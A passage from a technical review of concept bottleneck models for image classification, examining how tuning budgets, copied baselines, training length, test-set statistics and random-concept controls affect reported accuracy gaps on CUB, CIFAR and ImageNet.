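Let P(V ≤ v) be the probability that a randomly chosen configuration scores v or less. The best of n independent attempts scores v or less only if all n do, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. If scores can take only certain values, the expected best score is therefore

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over the possible scores and the bracket is the probability that the best attempt scores exactly v. Dodge and colleagues (2019) used this formula in *Show Your Work* to argue that papers should report accuracy together with the number of configurations tried.

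Suppose a model's configurations score 76, 77, 78, 79 or 80%, each with the same probability. A single attempt scores 78.0% on average, the best of four 79.4%, and the best of sixteen almost exactly 80%. Two copies of this model, one tuned sixteen times and the other once, would differ by about two points on average. If the copy tuned once were labelled a CBM, a reader would attribute the difference to the concepts.

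Further attempts soon add less. In this example, eighty attempts improve on sixteen by only 0.03 points. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of sixteen would be about 1.8 points above average and the best of eighty about 2.4. Unequal tuning therefore matters most when one model was hardly tuned at all, for instance because it was trained with settings that someone else chose for a different network.

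Some of the winner's lead on the validation set can be luck. For example, sixteen settings might all have a true accuracy of 80%. On a validation set of 1,200 images, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the winner would score about 82% if the errors were independent. On new test images it would score about 80%. Testing on separate images removes this advantage, provided the researcher didn't use them to choose the settings.

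CUB makes that mistake easy because it comes with only a training set and a test set. An author who doesn't set aside some training images has only the test images to tune on. Choosing the best of sixteen equally good models on the 5,794 test images could add about 0.9 points by luck. The real gain would be smaller, because similar models tend to fail on the same photographs.

### The search behind the bird models

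Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by moving a random fifth of CUB's training images into a validation set. For each bird model, they searched over two learning rates, four schedules for lowering the learning rate, and two strengths of regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights. These options give 16 combinations. Joint models also need a value for λ, and trying five values, for example, would raise the total to 80.

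The standard network has no concept weight to tune, but the multitask network does, and Koh and colleagues searched over it too. The 3.7-point gap to the multitask network is therefore between models with more similar search budgets than the 2.4-point gap to the standard network.

The expected-maximum formula describes a search over λ poorly because it models attempts as interchangeable draws, whereas lowering λ systematically moves the CBM closer to the standard network. Some of the accuracy gained by searching over λ comes from loosening the bottleneck, and more tuning of the standard network could not reproduce that gain.

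The selection criterion also differed between models. Koh and colleagues chose most models by task accuracy on the validation images, but chose the sequential model's concept predictor by concept accuracy. This puts the sequential model at a disadvantage in a comparison of task accuracy.

Selecting by concept accuracy could be a large disadvantage, because models with nearly the same concept accuracy can differ widely in task accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared joint CBMs after 100 and 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training images. Concept accuracy rose from 95.6% to 95.7%, while task accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.5%. Part of the joint model's 4.4-point lead over the sequential one in the results of Koh and colleagues may therefore come from the selection rule. To check, one could fit the linear label predictor to each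 candidate concept predictor and choose the pair with the best task accuracy, which would take little extra computation.

The final retraining on the combined training and validation images gave each bird model 5,994 photographs instead of about 4,800, or roughly 30 per species instead of 24. But it left no held-out images for deciding when to stop. Koh and colleagues write that they trained "until convergence", without giving a number of epochs or a threshold. That description is too vague for someone who wants to reproduce the 80.1%, because training length changed accuracy by almost nine points in Galliamov and colleagues' experiment.

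Koh and colleagues used a different procedure for the X-ray models. They trained them for 30 epochs and kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error for the severity grade, without retraining on the validation images. Keeping the best epoch means choosing among 30 candidates, though neighbouring epochs are too similar to count as independent attempts. They also tuned the learning rate and its schedule. The published learning-rate grid has three values, but two are identical, so one is probably a misprint.

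### One model, from 68% to 80%

Joint CBMs on CUB show how much these choices can matter. The table adds results from Saralajew and colleagues and from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024). All the models predict 200 species through the same kind of concept layer and are trained on concept and species labels together.

| Source | Backbone | Training | Task accuracy (%) |
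|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Training and validation images, until convergence | 80.1 |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Inception | 1,000 epochs | 79.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Photographs cropped to the bird | 77.2 |
| Saralajew and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Training images only, early stopping on concept accuracy | 72.6 |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Inception | 100 epochs | 70.8 |
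| Galliamov and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 100 epochs | 68.3 |

The highest and lowest accuracies are 11.8 points apart, about five times the gap that Koh and colleagues found between their joint CBM and their standard network. Subtracting each accuracy from that network's 82.5% gives gaps ranging from 2.4 to 14.2 points.

Experiments directly support two causes, training length and backbone. Training the Inception model for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised accuracy by 8.7 points, nearly all of the 9.3-point gap between the 100-epoch model and Koh and colleagues' model. Replacing Inception with a ResNet-18 at 100 epochs lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

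The 70.8% in both comparisons may come from someone else's run, because Galliamov and colleagues write that they reran the baselines as a check but reported the original papers' values. Their main contribution is a penalty that limits how much information about the image the concept scores carry, and they trained two versions of the penalized CBM themselves. These versions gained 8.0 and 8.3 points from the longer training and lost 2.5 and 2.4 points on the ResNet-18. The changes are similar to the ordinary CBM's, which removes most of the doubt about the 70.8%.

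Explanations for Saralajew and colleagues' 72.6% accuracy are more speculative. It is 4.3 points above Galliamov and colleagues' ResNet-18 result and 4.6 below Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 result. The stopping rule may have lowered accuracy, since concept accuracy can stop improving long before task accuracy does. The model was also trained on only 4,796 photographs, which were not cropped to the bird, and with a concept weight of 3. If that weight multiplies the average concept loss, it is almost three times as strong as Koh and colleagues' setting. No experiment changes these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

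### What a short training schedule does to a ranking

Training length also affects comparisons between CBM designs. In Galliamov and colleagues' main table, the ordinary joint CBM, trained for 100 epochs, reaches 70.8% accuracy. AR-CBM, which predicts concepts one after another, was trained for 200 epochs and reaches 76.1%. IntCEM, which represents each concept by a vector and is trained with simulated corrections, reaches 75.9% after 300 epochs.

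When trained for 1,000 epochs, the ordinary CBM reaches 79.5%, higher than every concept model in that table, including those with the new penalty. The other designs might also improve with more training, so the table doesn't establish which design is best. That would require training them all for equally long, or training each until it stops improving.

Comparing each design with and without the penalty is fairer, because the backbone and number of epochs stay the same. The penalty raised the joint CBM's accuracy by about 1.9 points at 100 epochs and by 1.1 or 1.5 points at 1,000, depending on the version. But Galliamov and colleagues put more work into the penalty than into the baselines, for which they kept the original papers' settings. Their first attempt at one version reached only 60.8%, ten points below the ordinary CBM. Limiting the size of the gradients raised this to between 65.0%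 and 66.3%, and blocking one gradient from reaching the image encoder raised it to 72.6%. They also tried six penalty strengths, though these made almost no difference. Some of the penalty's advantage may therefore come from this work on CUB, and similar work on the baseline could have reduced the difference.

Their black box reached 91.9% on CUB, which puts the ordinary joint CBM 21.1 points behind. Most of this gap is probably unrelated to concepts. The black box is 9.4 points more accurate than the standard network of Koh and colleagues, and the CBM would have gained 8.7 points from longer training. That leaves 3.0 points between Koh and colleagues' standard network and the 1,000-epoch CBM:

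91.9 − 70.8 = (91.9 − 82.5) + (82.5 − 79.5) + (79.5 − 70.8).

The middle bracket still compares models from different papers, so it is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. The appendix gives the backbone and number of epochs for each concept model but has no entry for the black box, so readers can't tell why the black box does so much better than Koh and colleagues' network.

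### Cropped birds and partial training data

The photographs can also differ. In their main benchmark, Huang and colleagues cropped each image to the annotators' box around the bird, then resized the birds to a common size. A post-hoc CBM on a ResNet-18 reached 77.3% accuracy on these images. In another experiment, they followed the released code of Yuksekgonul and colleagues and reported 58.8% for the post-hoc CBM, the figure from the original paper.

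Huang and colleagues say accuracies are lower in the second setting because it uses only part of the training data and does not crop the images. Their own model, which predicts concepts from learned image parts, fell 10.3 points, from 78.6% to 68.3%, while the post-hoc CBM fell 18.5 points. The amount of training data and the cropping change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The backbones may also differ, because the benchmark starts from networks pretrained on ImageNet, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues used one already trained on CUB.

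These differences might help explain why Yuksekgonul and colleagues' black box was 15.5 points less accurate on CUB than Oikarinen and colleagues', though both used a ResNet-18 from the same repository. If Yuksekgonul and colleagues prepared the photographs differently from the network's training images, that could have lowered its accuracy. Missing training images are a less likely explanation for the black box, because the network had already been trained to recognize the species. They would matter only if the researchers refitted its final layer.

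Cropping images to a human-drawn box makes the task easier, but it requires that box even at test time. Someone identifying birds from ordinary photographs would need another program to find the bird. Comparing accuracy on cropped images can still be fair, as long as both models receive the crops.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark meets this condition for eight backbones. Their black box is a single linear layer on the final features, and they train their ordinary CBM with concept and label losses together. The table gives accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points.

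| Backbone | Black box | Ordinary CBM | Gap | Post-hoc CBM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 1.6 | 77.3 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.1 | 3.2 | 80.5 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 2.0 | 80.8 | 0.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 1.7 | 79.3 | 1.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 1.8 | 80.7 | 1.5 |
| DeiT-Ti | 81.2 | 78.3 | 2.9 | 78.6 | 2.6 |
| DeiT-S | 82.2 | 79.6 | 2.6 | 79.1 | 3.1 |
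| Swin-S | 83.4 | 81.5 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 1.2 |

The ordinary CBM's gap averages 2.2 points, close to Koh and colleagues' 2.4, and never exceeds 3.2. By contrast, the accuracy of joint CBMs varies by almost 12 points across papers. Using the same data and backbone seems to remove most of this variation, so a gap measured within one paper is much more informative than a difference between accuracies from two papers.

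Huang and colleagues' CBM is about as accurate as the black box on average, with gaps from −0.6 to 1.2 points. It is trained with three additional losses, two of which make the backbone's features line up better with the image. Those two losses don't need concepts, so a black box could use them too. Without a black box trained that way as a control, the result doesn't establish that the bottleneck itself causes no loss of accuracy.

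### A baseline that passed through three papers

Authors often copy a baseline's accuracy from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the model. This saves computation and protects them from the suspicion that they ran a competing method badly. But the copied figure also depends on the earlier paper's preprocessing, search budget and rounding.

In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared their new method, SupCBM, with "Feat", a black box that predicts the class directly from the backbone's features. They described Feat as an upper bound on what a CBM can achieve, but SupCBM exceeded it on two datasets.

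| Dataset | Backbone | Feat (%) | SupCBM (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 88.80 | 89.22 | −0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.10 | 70.11 | −0.01 |
| CUB | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 86.41 | 85.98 | 0.43 |
| HAM10000 | Inception pretrained on skin lesions | 84.07 | 83.28 | 0.79 |

Sun and colleagues almost certainly copied their CIFAR baseline accuracies. They don't state whether they reran Feat, but the accuracies match those Oikarinen and colleagues published a year earlier to the second decimal, and two independent runs would be unlikely to agree that closely on both datasets. Their CIFAR figures for the label-free CBM also match the published ones exactly. The baseline figures go back to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who reported 88.8% and 70.1%.

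The backbone has the same name in all three papers, so the comparison is not obviously unfair. But the CIFAR-100 lead is smaller than the possible rounding error. A published accuracy of 70.1% could be anything from 70.05% to 70.15%, and 0.01 points is a single image in the 10,000-image test set. Du and colleagues later reported 70.19% for what appears to be a linear probe on the same encoder, which would put SupCBM slightly behind. On CIFAR-10 their black-box model reached 88.55%, so SupCBM keeps its lead there.

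That lead may come from a more flexible classifier. SupCBM uses GPT-4 to list five visible parts of each class and six descriptions of each part, such as a pointed beak. A layer on the backbone estimates a probability for each description, and a class's score is the sum of the probabilities of its descriptions. Sun and colleagues train this layer on the class labels as well as the concepts. Since each probability is a nonlinear function of the features, the summed scores can produce class boundaries that a single linear layer can't. A small nonlinear network on the same features would therefore be a better-matched baseline.

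Tuning could also explain some of SupCBM's lead. Sun and colleagues tuned SupCBM on held-out data, while the copied baseline kept whatever settings its original paper used. Running a linear probe and a small network with the same search budget would settle both questions, and these models take little compute to train on frozen features.

Some differences in data handling matter less. Sun and colleagues left out CUB's greyscale photographs, which reduced the test set from 5,794 to 5,790 images. Even if a model got all four wrong, leaving them out would raise its accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

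### Which post-hoc CBM a number belongs to

A paper that copies a figure can also leave out which version of the model it came from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built both a post-hoc CBM and a hybrid, PCBM-h. The hybrid isn't a CBM, because a second layer also takes the backbone's features directly as input. The next table shows the black-box accuracies from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, their CBM results as quoted by Huang and colleagues, and, in the last column, the figures that Sun and colleagues give for "P-CBM".

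| Dataset | Black box (%) | Post-hoc CBM (%) | Hybrid (%) | "P-CBM" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 84.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 56.60 |
| CUB | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 78.31 |
| HAM10000 | – | 94.7 | 96.2 | 70.69 |

The true post-hoc CBM is 11.1 points less accurate than the black box on CIFAR-10 and 18.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. The hybrid is only 1.7 and 2.1 points behind, because it can use features the concepts leave out. Citing the hybrid's accuracy as that of a post-hoc CBM would hide most of the gap.

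On CUB the gap was only 2.4 points, probably because the backbone had already trained on the birds.

Sun and colleagues report P-CBM figures that match neither the plain model nor the hybrid. They say P-CBM connects the image features to the label predictor, which fits the hybrid, but their CIFAR accuracies fall between those of the two versions. Those accuracies may belong to the version that takes its concepts from CLIP's text encoder instead of labelled images. On CUB, the difference comes at least partly from the backbone, because Sun and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14.

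The two figures for HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, are 24 points apart even though both papers used an Inception network pretrained on such images. A difference that large suggests the figures measure different things. For example, one could be the accuracy of separating malignant lesions from benign ones, and the other the accuracy of naming the exact type of lesion. A reader who copied 94.7% into Sun and colleagues' table would conclude that the post-hoc CBM beats its own black box by more than ten points.

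### Seeds and test images

Even when two models are trained with the same recipe, the measured accuracy gap between them is uncertain. Another random seed would produce slightly different models, and other test photographs would give slightly different accuracies. Most papers report only the variation between seeds.

If a model has accuracy p on n test images, the standard error from the choice of images is

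√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 80% accuracy on CUB's 5,794 test images, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/5,794), or about 0.53 points, so a 95% interval extends about one point on either side.

The variation between seeds can be much smaller than the sampling error from the test images. Saralajew and colleagues report 72.64% accuracy for their joint CBM, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points over three seeds, while the standard error from the test images is 0.59 points. The three runs agree closely partly because they are all tested on the same photographs. If the test set happens to contain sparrows that are unusually easy to classify, accuracy rises in all three runs, and the spread between them doesn't reveal it.

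Some published spreads look too small even as measures of seed variation. Galliamov and colleagues report 72.7% ± 0.0 over five runs for one of their penalized CBMs. Allowing for rounding, that is a standard deviation below 0.05 points, or about three photographs. The joint CBM of Koh and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, or about 17 photographs. It would be worth checking whether the five runs started from different random weights before relying on such a precise estimate of the penalty's gain.

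The standard network (82.5% accuracy) and the joint CBM (80.1%) classify the same test photographs. A blurred or half-hidden bird is difficult for both, so it lowers both accuracies and has little effect on the gap between them. Adding the variances of the two accuracies gives a standard error of 0.72 points for the gap, but this treats the models as if each had its own test set.

A paired comparison uses this fact by counting only the images on which exactly one model is right. Let b be the number that only the black box gets right and c the number that only the CBM gets right. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

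√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The 2.4-point gap in Koh and colleagues' results corresponds to 139 test images. If exactly one model were right on 10% of the test images (b = 359 and c = 220), the standard error would be 0.41 points instead of the unpaired 0.72. If the models made their mistakes independently, exactly one would be right on about 30% of the images, and the standard error would again be 0.72. How much pairing lowers the standard error therefore depends on how often the models fail on the same images, and counting those shared failures requires both models' predictions.

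Pairing does not remove the variation between seeds. Based on the spreads that Koh and colleagues report, the difference in accuracy between one run of the standard network and one of the joint CBM has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Combining this with the paired error gives a total error of about 0.65 points, so a gap of 2.4 points would still be clearly above zero. With five runs of each model, the total would fall to about 0.47 points. More runs could not reduce it much further, because the test set would still contain the same 5,794 photographs.

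For many smaller gaps, statistical significance depends on how many images exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. SupCBM's lead of 0.42 points on CIFAR-10 is 42 images out of 10,000, and the unpaired standard error is 0.44 points, so the lead could easily be chance. If exactly one model were right on only 3% of the images, the paired standard error would be 0.17 points, and the lead would be about two and a half times that error. But calculating the paired error requires both models' predictions for each image, and a baseline copied from an earlier table provides only a percentage.

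## Testing whether the accuracy passes through the concepts

A CBM can match the accuracy of a black box with the same backbone, data and tuning without depending on its concepts. If a bird classifier stays just as accurate when random strings of letters replace concepts like "black wings" and "hooked beak", its small accuracy gap to the black box is no evidence that the named attributes are enough to recognise a species. Researchers check for this by giving a CBM meaningless concepts, limiting how many concepts each class may use, and testing whether the concept scores alone can reproduce the model's predictions.

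### How two linear layers become one

The label-free CBM for ImageNet could reproduce a linear probe if its final layer were dense, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one. The same can happen in any CBM that has enough concepts and computes both its concept scores and its class totals with linear layers.

Let the k × d matrix W_c turn the backbone's d features into k concept scores, and let the C × k matrix W_F turn the scores into totals for C classes. Apart from constants, the CBM reproduces a linear probe with weights W exactly if W_F W_c = W. When W_c has rank d, the choice

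W_F = W (W_cᵀ W_c)⁻¹ W_cᵀ

satisfies this for every W. Rank d requires at least as many concepts as features, k ≥ d. The names of the concepts play no part in the argument.

Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the score for "striped" is 2z₁ + z₂ while the score for "long-tailed" is z₁ − z₂. Adding the scores gives 3z₁, and subtracting twice the second from the first gives 3z₂. The final layer can therefore recover both features and reproduce any linear classifier built on them, even if neither score has anything to do with stripes or tails.

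With fewer concepts than features, the CBM can usually only approximate the probe. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how good the approximation is when W_c contains nothing but random numbers from a normal distribution. For a single class total wᵀz + b, the expected squared error of the best approximation is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The factor (1 − k/d) appears because k random directions capture, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w. With 256 random concepts on 512 features, the bound is half of what it would be with no concepts at all. Accuracy can recover sooner than the totals do, since an error in a total changes the prediction only if it changes which class comes out highest.

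Fewer concepts may be enough in practice, because a backbone's features often vary in fewer dimensions than they have. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove that if the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts almost surely allow the features to be recovered exactly. For example, if 2,048 features varied in only 300 dimensions, 300 random concepts would be enough. For features on an m-dimensional curved surface, they use a theorem about how many random projections are needed to preserve distances. That number grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with the number of feature dimensions, d. The label predictor may then have to be nonlinear to recover the features.

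Limiting the number of nonzero weights in the final layer breaks the equivalence, because W_F in the formula above generally has no zeros. A nonlinear function inside the concept layer also breaks it, because the product of the matrices no longer describes the whole model. But the nonlinearity doesn't necessarily remove information. If the function is invertible, as tanh is, a flexible label predictor can undo it and recover the features.

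### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested the linear case on ImageNet100 with deliberately useless vocabularies. One list contained 2,500 random strings of lowercase letters, and another contained words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". Linear CBMs reached more than 85% accuracy with either list. The ResNet-50 backbone has 2,048 features, so 2,500 strings are enough to meet the rank condition.

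They then made the concept layer nonlinear by placing a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers. Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings now lowered accuracy from about 85% to roughly 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. This supports the claim that some of the accuracy depends on which concepts the model has. Tapli and colleagues make a stronger claim than their result supports, that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concept space.

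The table shows how the ReLU affects the accuracy gap. All four CBMs take their concept scores from SAIL, and the linear probe on the same ResNet-50 reaches 91.30%.

| Concept layer | Also trained on the probe's outputs | Accuracy (%) | Gap to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 87.96 | 3.34 |
| Linear | Yes | 90.37 | 0.93 |
| Nonlinear | No | 82.27 | 9.03 |
| Nonlinear | Yes | 85.56 | 5.74 |

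Someone who chose a CBM by its accuracy gap would choose the design with the smallest gap, 0.93 points, even though its accuracy hardly depends on the vocabulary. The nonlinear models lose about five points more, partly because their accuracy does depend on the concepts.

Training on the probe's outputs recovers some of the lost accuracy, but it again leaves open whether that accuracy passes through the concepts. It trains the final layer to match a model that has no concepts, using whatever information the concept scores contain. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to check such models for leakage.

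They also propose a check that requires no CBM training. A vision-language model scores every concept for an image, and a softmax turns the 100 highest scores into probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities is low when a few concepts stand out. With SAIL on ImageNet100, average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman-law terms and 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. The check is less reliable with CLIP and FLAIR. In four of the twelve combinations of dataset and vision-language model, all using one of these two models, the Roman-law terms had lower entropy than the relevant concepts. On CUB with CLIP, for example, average entropy was 4.42 for the Roman-law terms and 4.46 for the real bird attributes.

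Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the concept layer of a post-hoc CBM with random numbers instead of words, froze it, and trained only the final linear layer. As they added random concepts, accuracy on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset approached that of the network without a bottleneck. A linear decoder could also reconstruct the backbone's features from the concept scores with increasing accuracy.

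Post-hoc CBMs with concepts from GPT, ConceptNet (a database of common knowledge) and Broden (a collection of images labelled with textures, objects and their parts) did only slightly better than random layers of the same width. A post-hoc CBM with several hundred concepts can therefore nearly match its probe's accuracy mainly because several hundred numbers preserve most of the information in the features. Testing a random layer of the same width shows how much of the accuracy comes from width alone.

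### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Because random concepts work best in large numbers, Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing CBMs that use equally few. Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC), which Du and colleagues later held at about 30:

NEC(W_F) = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{(W_F)ᵢⱼ ≠ 0},

where i runs over the C classes, j runs over the k concepts, and the indicator is 1 for a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. If one class uses three concepts and another uses seven, the NEC of the two-class model is 5.

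To measure accuracy at NEC = 5, they train the final layer with a strong penalty on its weights and weaken the penalty step by step. They keep the version whose average is closest to five nonzero weights per class, then remove its smallest weights until the average is five. They chose five so that a person could look through every concept behind a decision. They also report accuracy averaged over NEC limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

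Their own model, VLG-CBM, takes candidate concepts for each class from a language model. Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds things described in words, then marks which candidates appear in each training image. The concept layer learns to predict those marks, and a sparse final layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

On CIFAR-10, a random concept layer came close to the best accuracy when the final layer could use many concepts. When it could use fewer, the random layer and the label-free CBM became less accurate, while VLG-CBM's accuracy barely changed. The table gives accuracy in percent at NEC = 5. LM4CV learns a small set of vectors in CLIP's shared space and names each one after the closest phrase from a language model.

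| Backbone | Dataset | Random concepts | LM4CV | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 67.55 | 53.72 | 78.69 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 29.52 | 14.64 | 44.82 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18.04 | 3.77 | 24.27 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CUB | 25.37 | 3.63 | 41.97 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 41.49 | – | – | 60.30 | 73.15 |
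| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | CUB | 68.91 | – | – | 53.51 | 75.79 |

LaBo is more accurate than the label-free CBM on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in the original papers, but 11.7 and 28.6 points less accurate in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison. They replaced LaBo's large CLIP encoder with the smaller ResNet-50 and also added a limit on weights that LaBo was not designed for, so the reversal can't be attributed to the limit alone.

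Loosening the NEC limit changes the margins between methods more than their order. On ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50, VLG-CBM leads the label-free CBM by 6.9 points at NEC = 5, but by only 0.5 when accuracy is averaged over the six limits. Reporting accuracy only at NEC = 5 can therefore make two methods look much further apart than they would be with somewhat longer explanations.

On the ResNet-18 already trained on birds, the random layer beats the label-free CBM by 15.4 points at NEC = 5. It also does well at looser limits. Its average over all six limits is 73.44%, which means that its average over the five limits from 10 to 30 is

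(6 × 73.44 − 68.91) / 5 = 74.35%.

The label-free CBM's published accuracy on this kind of backbone is 74.31%, with 25 to 35 weights per class. This is 2.4 points below the dense black box, and therefore about the same gap that concepts with no meaning would produce. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives random concepts an average accuracy of 66.1% over those five limits, well below the label-free CBM's published 71.95%.

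The two CUB rows suggest that random concepts score well when the backbone was trained on the same kind of classes. A network trained to tell 200 bird species apart arranges its features by species, so even a random direction through the feature space separates some of them well. With general-purpose CLIP features, random concepts reach only 25.37%. VLG-CBM beats random concepts by 35 points with CLIP features but by only 7 points with the bird-trained backbone. The CLIP result is therefore much better evidence that the concepts contribute something, even though its absolute accuracy is lower.

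Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether a prediction's five most important concepts faithfully explain it. For CUB models without a limit on NEC, they kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's. A user shown only the top five concepts of these models would often see reasons that don't produce the prediction. The same test changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, but its final layer already averaged five weights per class, so there was little to remove.

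### Objections to a fixed limit

A low NEC restricts random concept layers much more than trained ones. A trained layer with one unit per class could store the linear probe's totals, like the unnamed control for the label-free CBM. This model would have an NEC of 1 and match the probe's accuracy, even if none of its units detected the property it is named after. This is possible because NEC measures how many scores a class uses and doesn't limit how much information about the class each score can hold.

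VLG-CBM's training labels may encourage something like this. For each training image, Srivastava and colleagues run the detector only on the concepts listed for that image's class. If "hooked beak" is listed for albatrosses but not for gulls, the concept layer is trained to mark it as absent even for a gull whose beak is plainly hooked. The concept labels therefore contain class information before the final layer is trained. This could help explain why VLG-CBM loses almost no accuracy at NEC = 5 on the bird-trained backbone, where it scores 75.79% compared with an average of 75.82% over all six limits. Running the detector on every concept for every image would show how much the class lists contribute, but it would take far more computation.

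NEC can also penalise a model that uses its concepts properly. Koh and colleagues' independent CBM trains its label predictor on the true attributes and lets it use all 112. An NEC of 112 makes the model's explanations long, but it isn't evidence of leakage. A birdwatcher may also need more than five attributes to tell two similar sparrows apart.

Methods with a dense final layer fare worst. LM4CV connects every class to every concept, so an NEC of 5 limits it to five concepts for the whole dataset. Its accuracy on CUB is 3.63% because it must distinguish 200 species using the same five concept scores. VLG-CBM also uses an average of five concepts per species, but these can differ between species and come from a vocabulary of hundreds.

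The 2026 journal version of *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* adds that sparsity depends on how one trains the final layer, not on what the concept scores contain. The same concept layer can have an NEC of 5 or 50 depending on the penalty. This is an objection to using NEC to measure leakage, but not to using it to compare models with equally long explanations, especially if the comparison includes random concepts on the same backbone.

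### A fixed rule in place of the label predictor

If concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, a label predictor should be able to use them without having been trained on them. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. The true concepts determine which of 36 classes an object belongs to, so they could replace the learned label predictor with a fixed rule that always gives the right class when the concepts are correct.

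| CBM and source of its concept training | Learned label predictor (%) | Fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, images from the task itself | 100 | 100 |
| Post-hoc CBM, visually different images of the same concepts | 100 | 21 |
| Label-free CBM, true labels with 25% random errors | 100 | 98 |
| Label-free CBM, scores from CLIP | 99 | 54 |
| VLG-CBM, labels from Grounding DINO | 100 | 4 |

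All five models would have an accuracy gap of about zero, but with the fixed rule, their accuracies range from perfect to barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. The learned label predictor had adapted to whatever the scores contained, including consistent mistakes.

The row with 25% random errors shows that inaccurate labels are not always harmful. Let c* be the true concepts, c̃ the labels used in training and f(x) the backbone's features. Under the paper's assumptions, which cover the usual linear concept layers, training on c̃ finds the right concept layer if the average of (c̃ − c*) f(x)ᵀ is zero. Random errors are unrelated to the features, so they cancel out over many images. A detector that marks "boat" in any image with water makes errors that are correlated with the features, so the concept layer learns them.

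VLG-CBM's 4% result is not a fair estimate of how it handles photographs. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it often failed to detect simple shapes on a white background. A fixed rule may also do badly when the scores rank images correctly but are on the wrong scale. Still, the experiment shows that when the label predictor is learned, the concepts can fail almost completely without the failure showing in the accuracy gap.

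### One vocabulary for every method

CBMs from different papers usually have different concept vocabularies, so comparing their accuracies partly compares the vocabularies. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues removed this difference by giving LaBo, the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM the same expert vocabulary on each of three datasets. They compared the learned concepts with human annotations. They left out methods that discover concepts first and name them afterwards, since these can't work from a given vocabulary.

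LaBo and a post-hoc CBM with CLIP text concepts both apply a linear layer directly to CLIP's similarity scores. With the same encoder and concept list, their concept layers are equivalent, so any difference in accuracy comes from how they train the label predictor.

An expert list can also lower a method's accuracy below its published figure, even when the method is unchanged. CUB's cleaned list has 112 attributes, while CLIP ViT-L/14 compares images and text in 768 dimensions. A linear CBM with 112 concepts can't reproduce every linear probe on those features, though one with a thousand language-model phrases usually could. Part of such a drop would come from the shorter list and part from its content. A random layer with 112 units would help separate the two effects.

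Debole and colleagues measured concept quality by AUC, which, unlike accuracy, isn't inflated when concepts are rare. They found that labels from vision-language models can differ noticeably from human annotations, even when experts wrote the descriptions. The CBMs often predicted the right class from poor concepts, and across models, classification accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality. For example, a CBM may wrongly detect a necktie in a photograph and use it to classify the person correctly as a man, which still counts as a correct prediction when the accuracy gap is calculated.

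### An audit of accuracy on CUB

Human concept labels don't guarantee that accuracy passes through the concepts either, as Saralajew and colleagues found for CUB. They examined a joint CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. The CEM's label predictor uses the vectors, so it can draw on information missing from the scores that a user sees.

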